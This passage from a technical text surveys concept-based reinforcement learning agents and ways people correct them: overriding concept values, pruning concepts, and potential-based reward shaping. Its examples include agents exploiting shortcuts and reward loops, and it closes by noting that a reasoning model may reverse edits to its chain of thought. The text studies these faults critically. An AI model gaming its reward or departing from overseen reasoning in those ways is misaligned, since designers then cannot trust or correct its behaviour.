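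The action selector may also mishandle a mix of true and false values, such as when the target is correctly given as on the left but the strategy is wrongly given as "right". Skirzyński and colleagues found that partial correction can do harm even when no actions are involved. The accuracy of one of their picture classifiers fell from 86.9% to 83.4% when they corrected at most one concept per picture, even though every correction was right.

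In the trials with real robots, the evidence of harm is weak. A gap like the one between 12 and 16 wins occurs by chance 30% of the time. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. Distinguishing 60% from 80% takes about 80, four times as many as the team ran. In simulation, the success rate was 83% without correction, 81% with every concept except strategy corrected, and 78% with only orientation and position corrected. These differences could also be due to chance.

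Compared with no correction, partial correction on the robots either helped or made no visible difference. The best-supported lesson is that the concepts with the most errors are not always the ones to correct first. Strategy and target had the highest measured error rates, yet correcting both of them, along with range, did not help while the robots still had false angles and distances. Once those were right, the fall from 19 wins to 12 suggests that the remaining errors in strategy lost games. A supervisor who started with the concept that was wrong most often would have corrected target first and probably seen no improvement.

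### Forcing a concept to a chosen value

The oracle supplies true concept values, so its results show that the action selector uses true values well, but not whether each concept has the effect its name suggests. To test this, Zabounidis and colleagues forced individual concepts to fixed values in simulation, regardless of the actual situation. Other teams later ran similar tests on other reinforcement learning agents.

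In three-a-side games with the hard model, the researchers fixed the strategy concept and tracked the defenders' average position over 100 games. The defenders moved left when strategy was set to "left", towards where attackers following that script would come from, and right when it was set to "right". The effects convincingly match the names, because values that merely confused the agent would not move the defenders in opposite directions, each as a person would predict.

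The range concept also had the effect its name suggests. When the experimenters set it to "yes" over 1,000 two-a-side games, the defenders tried to tag far more often. An opponent is in range if it is near enough and close enough to straight ahead, so the action selector could have learned to rely on orientation and position instead. The test shows that it does use the range concept. The drawback for a supervisor is that a false "yes" can make a robot attempt a tag even when its own angles and distances show that no opponent is in range.

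For the target concept, the experimenters set the same attacker as both defenders' target, and the team won less often over 1,000 games, as expected if both defenders chased one attacker and left the other free. But almost any false value could make a team play worse, so measuring whether each defender drove towards its assigned attacker would have given stronger evidence.

The team reports no such test for orientation or position, the concepts that mattered most for correction. An experimenter could set the angle to an opponent 30 degrees to the left of its true value and check whether the robot turned left by about that much. The team also ran the forced-value tests only in simulation. On the real robots, the rise to 95% shows that the action selector responds usefully to the five true values together, but not how each value affects it alone.

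## Forcing concept values in later reinforcement learning agents

On the real tag robots, the oracle corrected the encoder's own mistakes. Later experiments with concept-channel agents seldom start from such mistakes, although papers often describe them with the same word, "intervention".

Researchers override an agent's concept values for three purposes. *Repair* replaces values that the agent's encoder got wrong. In *noise removal*, experimenters take an agent that reads the situation well, corrupt some of its concept values, and then restore the true ones. *Forcing* holds a concept at a chosen value, and Zabounidis and colleagues also tried this in simulation.

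In the delivery van example, the supervisor's correction on the morning of the low sun was a repair. Repairs measure how much correction helps with errors the van really makes. Engineers who scramble the pedestrian concept in every fifth frame and then restore it are removing noise, which shows that the action selector works once its inputs are true. If they hold the concept at "yes" on an empty road and check that the van brakes, they are forcing it. This test shows only that the concept affects the action.

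### Choosing which states to label

An encoder learns from examples of correct concept values. In the game of tag, a program supplied them at every step of training, but many tasks have no such program. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) trained agents with 300 to 5,000 labelled states. For comparison, they also ran a single-agent version of Zabounidis and colleagues' design, which used 1 million to 15 million.

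The agents play five games from screen images: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), two small gridworlds, and the Atari games Boxing and Pong. The action selector has no side path that bypasses the concepts. When a concept has a fixed set of values, the selector receives only the most probable one, so the encoder cannot leak information through graded probabilities.

LICORICE collects its labels in rounds, because an untrained agent sees little of the game. In DoorKey, one of the gridworlds, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square, and an untrained agent may never get through the door. In each round, the current agent plays and an annotator labels some of the states it visits. The encoder trains on all the labels so far, and then the action selector trains for reward while the encoder stays frozen. The improved agent then plays the next round.

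Consecutive frames look almost alike, so labelling them all would waste effort. LICORICE keeps each state with a small probability (10% in most of the games) until it has four to ten times as many candidates as the annotator can label. Five encoders, which train separately on the existing labels, then predict the concepts for every candidate. For a concept with a fixed set of values, a state s gets the score

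α(s) = 1 − (share of the encoders that give the most common answer)

If three encoders predict "door open" and two predict "door closed", the score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, the score is 0. For a continuous concept, the score is the variance of the five predictions. The annotator labels the states with the highest scores, and the five encoders are retrained. This repeats until the round's budget runs out.

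In the main experiments, the labels came from the games' own data rather than a human annotator. With 300 labelled states, the DoorKey agent earned 99% of the reward of an agent with true concepts, and 5% of its concept values were wrong. It earned 78% without the step that thins out similar frames, and 82% when the team ignored disagreement between the encoders.

### Removing noise that the experimenters added

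For their override test, Ye and colleagues corrupted the concept values. In CartPole, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every concept. In three of the other games, they changed each concept value with probability 0.2. DoorKey has 12 concepts, so about 93% of its time steps contain at least one wrong value.

They then reset each concept alone to its true value and ranked the concepts by how much reward this recovered. Finally, they corrected the concepts in that order, keeping the earlier corrections in place. The noise had reduced the reward considerably, and the reward rose as they corrected more concepts.

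The ranking partly reflects how the noise was scaled. In CartPole, the pole's angle stays between −0.21 and 0.21, so noise of 0.2 makes a reading almost useless. The same noise hardly affects a reading of the cart's position, which ranges from −2.4 to 2.4.

The success of full correction is unsurprising. In most of these games, the action selector learned from an encoder that was nearly always right, so true values return it to roughly the inputs it trained on, and no side path interferes. The test does show that the action selector uses its concepts, but it is much weaker evidence of how well correction would work on real mistakes, which tend to persist. An agent that misreads a door at random in one frame will probably read it correctly in the next, but an encoder that cannot recognise an open door from one side will misread it in every frame, and the agent may stand there until time runs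 out.

Ye and colleagues also show two DoorKey scenes in which changing a single yes-or-no concept, whether the door is open, corrects the agent's action. They present these as hypothetical cases in which the encoder got that value wrong. The results are encouraging for correcting agents quickly, but two chosen scenes can't show how often this works.

### Agents that learned from faulty labels

Ye and colleagues also replaced the annotator with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can answer questions about images. In DoorKey, GPT-4o got 30% of the concept values wrong, and the encoder trained on its labels got 31% wrong. GPT-4o was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open, compared with 50% for random guessing. The agent still earned 83% of the maximum reward. In the other gridworld, where the agent dodges moving obstacles, GPT-4o mislabelled 13% of values and the agent earned 88% of the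 maximum. In CartPole, Boxing and Pong, the agents earned less than a quarter of the maximum.

These agents would suit a repair test very well, because their encoders make real mistakes and the games can supply the true values. Ye and colleagues report no such test. Its outcome is hard to predict because the action selector was trained on the faulty encoder's output. If the encoder often reports an open door as closed, reward training may have taught the action selector to ignore that concept and walk on anyway, so correcting the value to "open" would change little. Koh and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in classifiers, where label networks trained on predicted concepts made less use of true ones.

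With 1,000 correctly labelled states, the Pong agent earned 99% of the maximum reward although 65% of its concept values were wrong. Many of these errors may be near misses, since each Pong concept has dozens or hundreds of possible values and only an exact match counts as right. Still, a person who checked only the score would miss the errors, which are visible in the concept channel.

GPT-4o would also make a poor corrector for an encoder that it had taught, since it would probably repeat many of the same mistakes.

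### Errors left by unfinished training

Raman and colleagues came closer to testing repair. They deliberately undertrained both the encoder and the action selector so that the agent would make many mistakes of its own, then corrected a random half of the concepts.

Their main question was which concepts to put on the list in the first place. They compare two states s and s′ by

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

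where Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Among all pairs of states with identical concept values, the largest D is the list's *abstraction error*, ε. So ε measures how much the list leaves out, which no override of the listed concepts can restore. The best policy that uses only these concepts loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy overall, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts reward at each further step. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 20,000 times ε, so it's too loose to predict an agent's actual loss. It is more useful as a reason to prefer lists with a small ε, and their algorithm searches for such a list.

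After the corrections, agents with the lists this algorithm chose earned more than agents with lists from other selection methods: 40% more in CartPole, 87% more in a gridworld, 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in Boxing. Raman and colleagues take this to mean that well-chosen concepts make correction more effective. But the figures compare only rewards after correction, and the agents with better lists may also have earned more before it. For example, an agent that correction raises from 80 to 90 points ends up ahead of one that it raises from 40 to 85, even though the second agent gained far more.

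The theorem has the same limit. It proves that, under two assumptions about how concept errors affect different lists, the list with the smaller ε earns at least as much at every level of correction, but not that this list gains more from each correction. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of concepts affects how well a corrected agent performs, and weaker evidence of how much the corrections themselves helped.

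### Using false values to study teamwork

In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) used forcing to diagnose whether an agent relies on a given concept. His agents, called concept bottleneck policies, choose their actions from concepts alone. Each agent has concepts about itself, its teammates and the objects around it. Grupen replaced a concept's value with a fixed one, such as 0, and measured how far the reward fell.

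In a cooking game, two agents carry tomatoes to a pot and deliver the soup. The kitchen had ingredients and tools on both sides, so agents could share the work or cook separately. Grupen trained ten policies and tested each over 100 games with five random seeds, forcing every concept about the teammate to a fixed value. In one pair, one agent filled the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup, and the reward collapsed under this override. In another pair, each agent cooked on its own side, and the reward did not fall. The reward without any override could not have shown this difference, because both strategies complete the task.

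He then fixed the value of each teammate concept in turn. In the coordinating team, only the teammate's orientation mattered. Grupen repeated the test with orientations the agent had and had not met in training, in case unfamiliar values alone were disrupting it, and got consistent results. When he trained new policies without the orientation concept, they relied on whether the teammate was holding soup. A concept's importance depended on which other concepts were included, so a supervisor who had learned which value to watch in one team could be wrong about another.

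Two agents may be coordinating even if forcing the value of a teammate concept leaves their reward unchanged. Another chapter of the thesis describes agents that chase a target without seeing one another. They coordinate through fixed roles, with each always approaching from its own side. Forcing a teammate concept would not reveal this kind of teamwork. Grupen limits his conclusion to agents that respond to signals from each other.

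Forcing the values of an agent's concepts about *itself* revealed idle team members. When both cooks worked, this intervention sharply reduced the reward. When one cook never moved, forcing its concepts about itself changed nothing. In a game of capture the flag, one agent depended on its concepts about itself, the opposing attacker and its home flag, while its teammate depended on concepts about both flags and all the other agents. Grupen inferred that the first was defending and the second attacking, which matched what he saw when he watched them play.

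These tests could help a supervisor find the concepts whose errors would do the most damage. But Grupen kept the false values in place throughout, whereas an encoder may estimate a teammate's orientation incorrectly for only a moment. The fall in reward is therefore a poor estimate of the harm an ordinary mistake does.

How often an agent uses a concept is also a poor guide to how much that concept matters. The Go-playing agent in *Prism* assigns one numbered concept to each board state. The experimenters picked one concept at a time and played random legal moves whenever it was active, over 500 games per concept. The most common concept was active in 33% of states, but random moves there lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. Another concept was active in 15.4% of states, and random moves there lowered the win rate by 48.2 points. Because the experimenters replaced the move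 rather than the concept, the test measures how much good play matters in those states, not the effect of changing the concept value.

Forcing a concept value can also change an agent's predictions. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) put concepts inside a world model, a network that predicts what a robot will see next. When he set "moka pot" to 0 and "pan" to 1, the predicted image changed. A planner using these predictions would plausibly act differently, but the changed image alone doesn't show that it would.

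### Concepts that nobody defined in advance

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, trained teams of StarCraft units without any concept labels. Each unit has 16 unnamed concept slots, which the network learns to fill while learning to play. Each slot has a probability p between 0 and 1, and passes on

c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

Here c⁺ and c⁻ are two lists of 16 numbers that the network computes from what the unit has seen and done. They are supposed to represent the concept's presence and absence.

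After training, the team named the slots. A separate part of the network reconstructs each unit's observation from its concepts, so the team measured how strongly each slot affected each part of the reconstruction, such as "enemy 1" or "last action". They then matched each part to one slot, which gave names to 11 slots in a battle of three allied units against five enemies.

In the override test, they fixed one slot's p at 0 or 1 and let the team play ten games. Without an override, the team won every game.

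| Name given to the slot | Wins out of 10 with p = 0 | Wins out of 10 with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Enemy 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Enemy 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Enemy 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Enemy 5 | 7 | 8 |
| The unit's own state | 0 | 6 |
| Movement direction | 1 | 7 |
| Last action | 6 | 9 |

Forcing any of the other three slots, for unit type and the two teammates, gave seven to nine wins. Ten games per setting is a small sample. If the unmodified team's record also comes from ten games, a fall from ten wins to six has a p-value of 0.09 under Fisher's exact test, and only six of the 22 settings gave fewer than six wins. But the team lost at least one game in every setting, which chance can hardly explain, so the slots clearly influence play.

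This influence doesn't show that forcing a value can repair an agent's mistakes. The team already won every game, so there were no failures to correct and its win rate could only fall. Nobody has defined when "the unit's own state" should be 0 or 1, so the researchers had no correct value to restore, and a person watching the game could not tell which value was right.

The names are also a weak guide to what an override will do. All five enemies are the same type of unit, yet the team won anywhere from zero to seven games depending on which enemy's slot was fixed at 0. The slot for enemy 1 has the best support for its name. In one game, its activation fell as that enemy moved away and dropped sharply when the enemy died. Yet the team lost at least eight games in ten when this slot was fixed at either value.

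The design may explain this. Fixing p only chooses between c⁺ and c⁻, and both lists still change with the unit's observations. Either list could carry an enemy's position or health, which a person could not see or correct through p. Each slot may therefore let information bypass p.

To test whether correcting a slot can turn losses into wins, Sun and colleagues would need games that the team loses because the slot's value is wrong, and a rule for setting the correct value. For enemy 1, the rule might depend on whether that enemy is alive and nearby. They could then replay the lost games, apply the rule at every step, and count how many the team wins.

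## Atari agents corrected by removing concepts and rewarding others

Pruning concepts and adding concept-based rewards, unlike overrides, change what an agent learns. Delfosse and colleagues tried both on Atari-playing agents called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. These agents use only concepts that people defined before training, whereas the StarCraft units' concept slots got their names after training.

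### Objects, relations and a decision tree

A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen, with each object's class (such as "ball"), size, colour, position now and one step ago, and sometimes the direction it faces. Fixed formulas then turn these properties into relations, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the velocity of one. People write the formulas, so this part of the encoder needs no training.

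The action selector begins as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. It receives the properties and relations as one list of numbers and learns by playing for 20 million frames. Its inputs have names, but its weights are as hard to read as any other network's, so the team converts the trained network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. At one point in the tree for Skiing, the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

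The tree is a copy of the network, so anyone who finds something surprising in it still has to check that the agent plays that way. SCoBots have no residual layer like the one in the tag robots' soft model. Object properties can skip the relation stage and go straight to the action selector, but they also have names, and a user can prune them.

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine games and compared them with ordinary agents that learned from the screen's pixels using the same algorithm. The SCoBots scored higher in seven games, the same in Skiing and slightly lower in Freeway. None of the games requires navigating a maze, as Ms. Pac-Man does, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

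### The shortcut in Pong

In Pong, two paddles move up and down on opposite sides of the screen and hit a ball back and forth. A side scores when the other misses, and the first to 21 points wins. Both kinds of agent beat the game's built-in opponent by 16 or 17 points on average.

The tree showed that the SCoBot oddly based one of its moves on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, without using the ball's position. Delfosse and colleagues found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. They had a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent that keeps level with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always level with the ball. They suggest that the paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball can flicker on the screen.

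To test this reading of the tree, they made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the SCoBots and the pixel-based agents fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had not revealed this weakness. For the pixel-based agents, the maps marked the ball and both paddles, which seemed a sensible basis for playing Pong.

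Hiding the opponent is a slightly crude test, because it gives the action selector a combination of inputs that never occurred in training, which alone could disturb it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a variant in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving whenever the ball travels towards the agent, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is going. They report that altering the opponent's behaviour also lowers the agents' scores, which makes the shortcut the most likely explanation.

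### Deleting the opponent

The team corrected the agent by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent plays well whether or not the opponent is visible.

Correcting the agents required a new round of training. No one removed the opponent concept from an already trained agent to see whether it would recover. The appendix gives separate learning curves and training times for unguided agents and "guided" ones, which a person has corrected in some way. A guided Pong agent took 5 hours 42 minutes to train, and an unguided one took 7 hours 41 minutes.

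Each score below is an average over three training runs. All guided agents have shorter lists of concepts, and the ones for Kangaroo and Skiing also received added rewards.

| Game | Pixel-based agent | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 | 3,035 |
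| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 | −4,336 |

In Pong, the pruned agent scored 17.5 and the unpruned agent 17.2, which is practically the same because scores varied by almost 2 points between runs. The pruned agent also succeeded against the invisible opponent, but hiding the opponent could not affect it because its inputs were the same in both versions of the game. The experiment's actual finding is that an agent can learn to play Pong well from the ball and its own paddle alone.

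Removing only the distance between the two paddles would probably not have been enough, because the list also includes each paddle's height, and a network can easily subtract one height from the other. Removing the opponent as an object removes its position and every relation that depends on it.

But the opponent's position is also legitimately useful. A good player looks at where the opponent is and aims elsewhere, which the pruned agent can never learn to do. This doesn't noticeably hurt its play against the built-in opponent, whose paddle always follows the ball and so leaves few gaps to aim at. A different opponent might leave half of the screen open, and the pruned agent couldn't detect it.

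In Boxing, the agent scored lower after pruning. The team removed the concepts they considered unimportant for each game, and the guided agent scored 69, compared with 97 for the unguided one. Pruning had removed the boxers' previous positions, and the remaining list did not include speed or velocity, so the agent could tell where both boxers were but not how they were moving. This plausibly explains the lower score, although the team did not test it. An expert who prunes by judgment needs to compare the new agent with the old one on the ordinary task as well as on the fault being corrected.

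### Paying for progress

The other way to guide a SCoBot is with a concept-based reward, which the team used in Pong to speed up early learning. The built-in opponent returns most shots, so an agent usually scores only by hitting the ball with the outer three pixels of its paddle. An untrained agent manages this about once in 2,230 steps, so it gets little reward to learn from. With a penalty proportional to the vertical distance between paddle and ball, it scored about once in 820 steps.

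Delfosse and colleagues also observed that agents with this penalty did not rely on the opponent, but they give no figures. The reward alone doesn't rule out the shortcut, because an agent that follows the opponent's paddle also stays close to the ball and so avoids nearly all of the penalty. The paddle lags slightly behind the ball, which gives the agent a slight reason to follow the ball instead. Pruning prevents the shortcut by removing the concepts the agent would need to follow the opponent.

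In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys hold her joey captive. According to Delfosse and colleagues, agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys because this earns more points in the long run than climbing. The added reward is for progress along the route. On each floor, the agent gains one point for every pixel it moves towards the correct side and loses one for every pixel it moves the other way. It also gains a fifth of a point for each pixel it climbs. The added reward is zero right after a game starts or the agent loses a life.

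The guided agents completed the level far more often than the unguided ones and also scored more points in the game. In the table, the pixel-based agents trained under the same conditions as the SCoBots averaged only 790 points. Those that the team trained on an older version of the game software with different settings averaged 13,297, more than three times the guided SCoBots' score. The paper's claim that pixel-based agents achieve high scores without completing levels therefore fits only the agents trained on the older version.

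In Skiing, the agent should race downhill and pass between pairs of flags. The game subtracts 3 to 7 points per step for elapsed time, but rewards the agent for the flags only at the finish. The training algorithm discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its size. If passing one pair of flags is worth 500 points at the finish, it is worth only about 3 points at the start, which is hard to detect among everything else that happens on the way.

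The team first rewarded the agent for approaching the next pair of flags, and it learned to stop between them. After they added a reward for downhill speed, it averaged a score of −6,530. Delfosse and colleagues describe this as reaching human scores, but it is 83% on their own scale, where random play is 0% and a human is 100%. The unguided SCoBots and the pixel-based agents did worse than random play.

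### A sign error in the printed reward

Delfosse and colleagues print the first Skiing reward in two forms. One is the change in the skier's distance D to each of the two flags,

R₁ = Σ (Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁)

and the other is the sum of the two horizontal distances,

R₁ = D(player, flag 1) + D(player, flag 2)

If the distances are ordinary distances and the weight is positive, both formulas reward the wrong behavior. When the distances to the flags shrink from 40 and 60 pixels to 35 and 55, the first formula gives −10, so the agent loses points for approaching them. With the second formula, if the flags are 30 pixels apart, the distances add up to 30 anywhere between them. At 40 pixels from the midpoint, they are 25 and 55, which add up to 80, so the agent would earn more by staying away.

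The formula for Pong has the same problem. It is printed as the plain distance to the ball, although the text describes it as a punishment. The general formula for concept-based rewards allows negative weights, so a minus sign may just be missing from the individual terms. The skier's behaviour supports this, since an agent that earned points for distance would have no reason to stop between two flags.

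The minus sign in the second formula gives the skier a reason to stop. A skier between the flags loses 30 points a step. If it goes through and the next pair is 40 pixels to one side, the loss rises to 80 until the skier has moved across. The game's own penalty of 3 to 7 points for lost time is too small to offset that increase.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who adds a reward would like to know beforehand whether it only helps the agent learn or also changes what the agent should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, answered this with a theorem. The designer picks any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. For every move from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives the additional reward

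F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that a policy that is best with this reward is also best without it.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later step. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the value of every policy shifts by the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same, not just which policy is best.

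For the skier who stopped between the flags, let Φ be minus the sum of the distances to the two flags, so that Φ is −30 between flags 30 pixels apart. A skier who stands still there receives 0.99 × (−30) + 30 = 0.3 points at every step. Discounted forever, these points total 30, which is the same −Φ(s₀) that every other policy collects from that spot, so the reward doesn't favor stopping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that single steps around a loop may earn points, but no policy can raise its total by going around it.

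The cancellation can be incomplete when a game ends, because a nonzero potential in the last state remains in the sum and may differ from one ending to another. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) therefore limits the guarantee to tasks that go on forever or finish in a state that the agent never leaves. A designer can meet this condition by setting the potential of a finished game to zero.

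*Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem's converse: if an added reward doesn't have this form, there is some task in which every policy that is optimal with the reward is suboptimal without it. Other rewards aren't always harmful, but a designer who uses one has to examine the particular task. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures to added rewards without the potential form, and showed how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals.

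### A small example with three plans

This example uses an invented game modelled on Kangaroo, with a discount factor of 0.9. On the bottom floor, the agent can punch monkeys for 2 points a step. It can also climb one floor per step. Reaching the joey, three floors up, earns 20 points and ends the game. From either floor in between, the agent can also drop back to the bottom in one step.

Punching forever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 points. Climbing to the joey is worth 0.9² × 20 = 16.2 points because the reward is delayed by two steps, so the agent's best plan is to punch.

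Suppose the designer adds a potential of k points per floor, with zero for the finished game. The three climbs then bring extra rewards of 0.9k, 0.8k and −2k. After discounting, these add up to 0.9k + 0.72k − 1.62k = 0, so the agent will still do best by punching, however large k is.

If a plain concept-based reward replaces this, giving α points for each floor climbed and no penalty for dropping, the climb to the joey is worth 16.2 + 2.71α. But the agent can now also earn reward by climbing two floors, dropping to the bottom and starting again. This plan is worth 1.9α / (1 − 0.9³), or about 7α.

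| Added reward | Punch monkeys | Rescue the joey | Climb two floors, drop, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **20.0** | 16.2 | 0 |
| Potential, any k | **20.0** | 16.2 | 0 |
| 2 points per floor | 20.0 | **21.6** | 14.0 |
| 5 points per floor | 20.0 | 29.8 | **35.1** |

A reward weight of 2 corrects the agent, but with a weight of 5 it stops punching and never rescues the joey, because finishing the game would end its reward for climbing. Only weights between about 1.4 and 3.8 produce a rescue. A designer who knew only that punching was too attractive might well pick a large weight to be safe and cause this new fault.

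### What Kangaroo and Skiing each needed

The theorem applies differently to these two games. A good score in Skiing already requires speed and passing between the flags, so the agent only needs help learning to do both. A potential based on the distance to the next flags would have given that help without making it worthwhile to stop, and the team might not have needed the speed reward to undo the effect of the first reward.

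*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes another option for such cases, a method called PIES that shrinks the added reward during training until the agent is learning from the original reward alone. This would suit Skiing, but in Kangaroo it would gradually remove the correction.

If punching really does earn the most points in Kangaroo, then the agent that stays on the bottom floor is playing the way the game rewards. Adding a potential-based reward can't correct this, because it doesn't change which policy is best. The added reward has to make a different policy best, so it can't have the form that Ng and colleagues require.

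The reward that Delfosse and colleagues used does break it, though less than one might expect. Roughly speaking, it pays for the change in a measure of progress Φ, without discounting. This equals

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is a potential-based reward, so it cannot change which policy is best. The remaining term adds a reward of 1% of Φ at every step when γ = 0.99. An agent that has got 300 points along the route therefore effectively gets 3 points per step for being there. Whether this outweighs the points from punching monkeys depends on how often monkeys appear and how many points each gives, which the paper does not calculate.

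The reward also departs from the potential-based form when the kangaroo loses a life. A potential-based reward would subtract points for the lost progress, but this reward is zero at that moment. If she restarts at the bottom, she can earn the same progress points again, like the agent in the example that climbs and drops. The number of lives limits how often this can happen, and the guided agents completed the level, which suggests that they did not learn to exploit it.

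The scores don't show how the correction worked. The guided agents earned more of the game's own points than the unguided ones (4,050 against 2,777), so heading for the joey did not lower their score in this experiment. Perhaps the unguided agents had not yet found a high-scoring way to punch, and the added reward mainly helped the guided agents discover the route upwards. But pixel-based agents scored 13,297 points on the older version, which suggests that higher-scoring play exists. With much longer training, guided agents might find it too and go back to punching, unless the added reward is large enough to prevent this.

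### How much of the correction came from the concepts

Delfosse and colleagues assumed that the agent already had a working object detector. In the experiments, a companion program called OCAtari supplied the objects from the game's memory, so the first stage of the encoder made almost no mistakes. The pixel-based agents had to learn to recognise the objects while learning to play. Two of the SCoBots' designers later acknowledged this problem in *Interpretable End-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024), which says that comparing such symbolic agents with pixel-based ones "is not fair". Their version of SCoBots learns to find the objects from the screen.

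A learned detector would create new problems for both kinds of correction. If the detector sometimes mistook the opponent's paddle for the ball, pruning the opponent would not keep its position out of the channel. Detection errors would also affect rewards computed from concepts. An agent rewarded for being near the ball could earn points near anything the detector labelled "ball".

The evidence is also limited because no pixel-based agent received the same corrections. The team could have trained one with the opponent hidden from the start, which is the pixel version of pruning. Delfosse and colleagues infer from the pruned SCoBot's success that pixel-based agents should be able to play without seeing the opponent. The team could also have given a pixel-based agent the progress reward in Kangaroo. That reward requires the kangaroo's position during training, which the game's memory provides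 regardless of what the agent sees.

The results show that these corrections work in agents with a concept channel, but not that they require one. This caveat applies most to rewards, which can be changed for any type of agent. *HackAtari* (2024), a set of modified Atari games, lets designers change the reward to give an agent a different goal, such as playing a shooting game peacefully. Pruning benefits more directly from named concepts, because deleting "opponent" from a list is simpler than painting it out of every image. The decision tree also helped the team find the fault.

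The guided agents differ from the unguided ones in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which change corrected them. The guidance for Pong removed the opponent, but also colours, orientation, speed, several relations and two redundant actions. None of these others is likely to have caused the shortcut, but testing an agent with the same reduced list plus the opponent would have settled whether removing the opponent corrected the agent.

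In Kangaroo, it matters more that several changes were made at once. The guided agent kept only 8 of the 18 possible actions. The ten it lost include all eight that combine a punch with a movement, so it could punch only while standing still. This may have made punching a less effective way to score, in which case the rescues are partly due to the missing actions rather than the reward. The guided agent's concepts also covered only the two objects closest to it. Measuring the effect of the reward alone would require training two agents with the same concepts and actions, one with the reward and one without.

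### Modified games as a test of the correction

HackAtari grew out of the same line of work as the invisible opponent in Pong. The source code of Atari games is not public, so HackAtari's designers change them by overwriting values in memory while the games run. Blüml and colleagues used it to test whether agents can cope with games *easier* than the ones they trained on. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In one version of Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts threaten the player on the way to the joey.

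About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a modified version. On average, they did better on the modified version in 13 of the 15 games. The agents mostly did worse. Even IMPALA, the strongest of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

SCoBots held up best, with an overall drop of 20% across a wider set of 17 games. They lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games that people also played. Changes of colour hardly affected them or the other agents that work from lists of objects, as one would expect if an object's position doesn't depend on its colour. But all of these agents did much worse in most of the games where the rules or the objects' behaviour had changed.

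These figures cover the design as a whole, so they don't show the separate effect of pruning or of added rewards. They do suggest that Pong was not an isolated case. An agent can work entirely from named concepts and still combine them in a way that fails when the game changes slightly. Pruning the opponent removed one shortcut that the team had already found. For each further shortcut, someone would have to diagnose the problem, decide what to delete or reward, and train the agent for another few hours.

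The Kangaroo version without monkeys would be a good check on the guided agents in particular. An agent that has learned to look for the joey should reach it more easily when there are no monkeys to punch, but an agent that has learned only a fixed sequence of moves timed around the monkeys might not.

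## Editing the written reasoning of language-model agents

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before it answers. If the model also controls tools, such as a command line or an email account, it is an agent, and its chain of thought is a language channel that whoever runs the model can edit.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) writes the process in two steps. The model produces its reasoning r from the prompt x, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and then produces the answer y from both:

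rᵢ = LM(x, r₁…rᵢ₋₁), then yⱼ = LM(x, r, y₁…yⱼ₋₁)

The same network, LM, does both steps, so it is both instructor and executor. The prompt x also feeds directly into the answer, which creates a side path.

Instructors in MiniRTS gave short orders, but a reasoning model may write thousands of words for one decision, so an edited sentence is a much smaller part of the text. The model also keeps writing after the edit, so it can repeat deleted text or reverse an addition. Because the reward usually depends on the outcome, nothing forces the answer to follow from the written reasoning. Training for reward can also cause semantic drift, as in MiniRTS.

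Some experimenters make the model answer immediately after an edit, and others let it continue reasoning. An edit that succeeds in the first case can fail in the second, because the model has time to depart from the edited reasoning.

### Cutting reasoning short and planting mistakes

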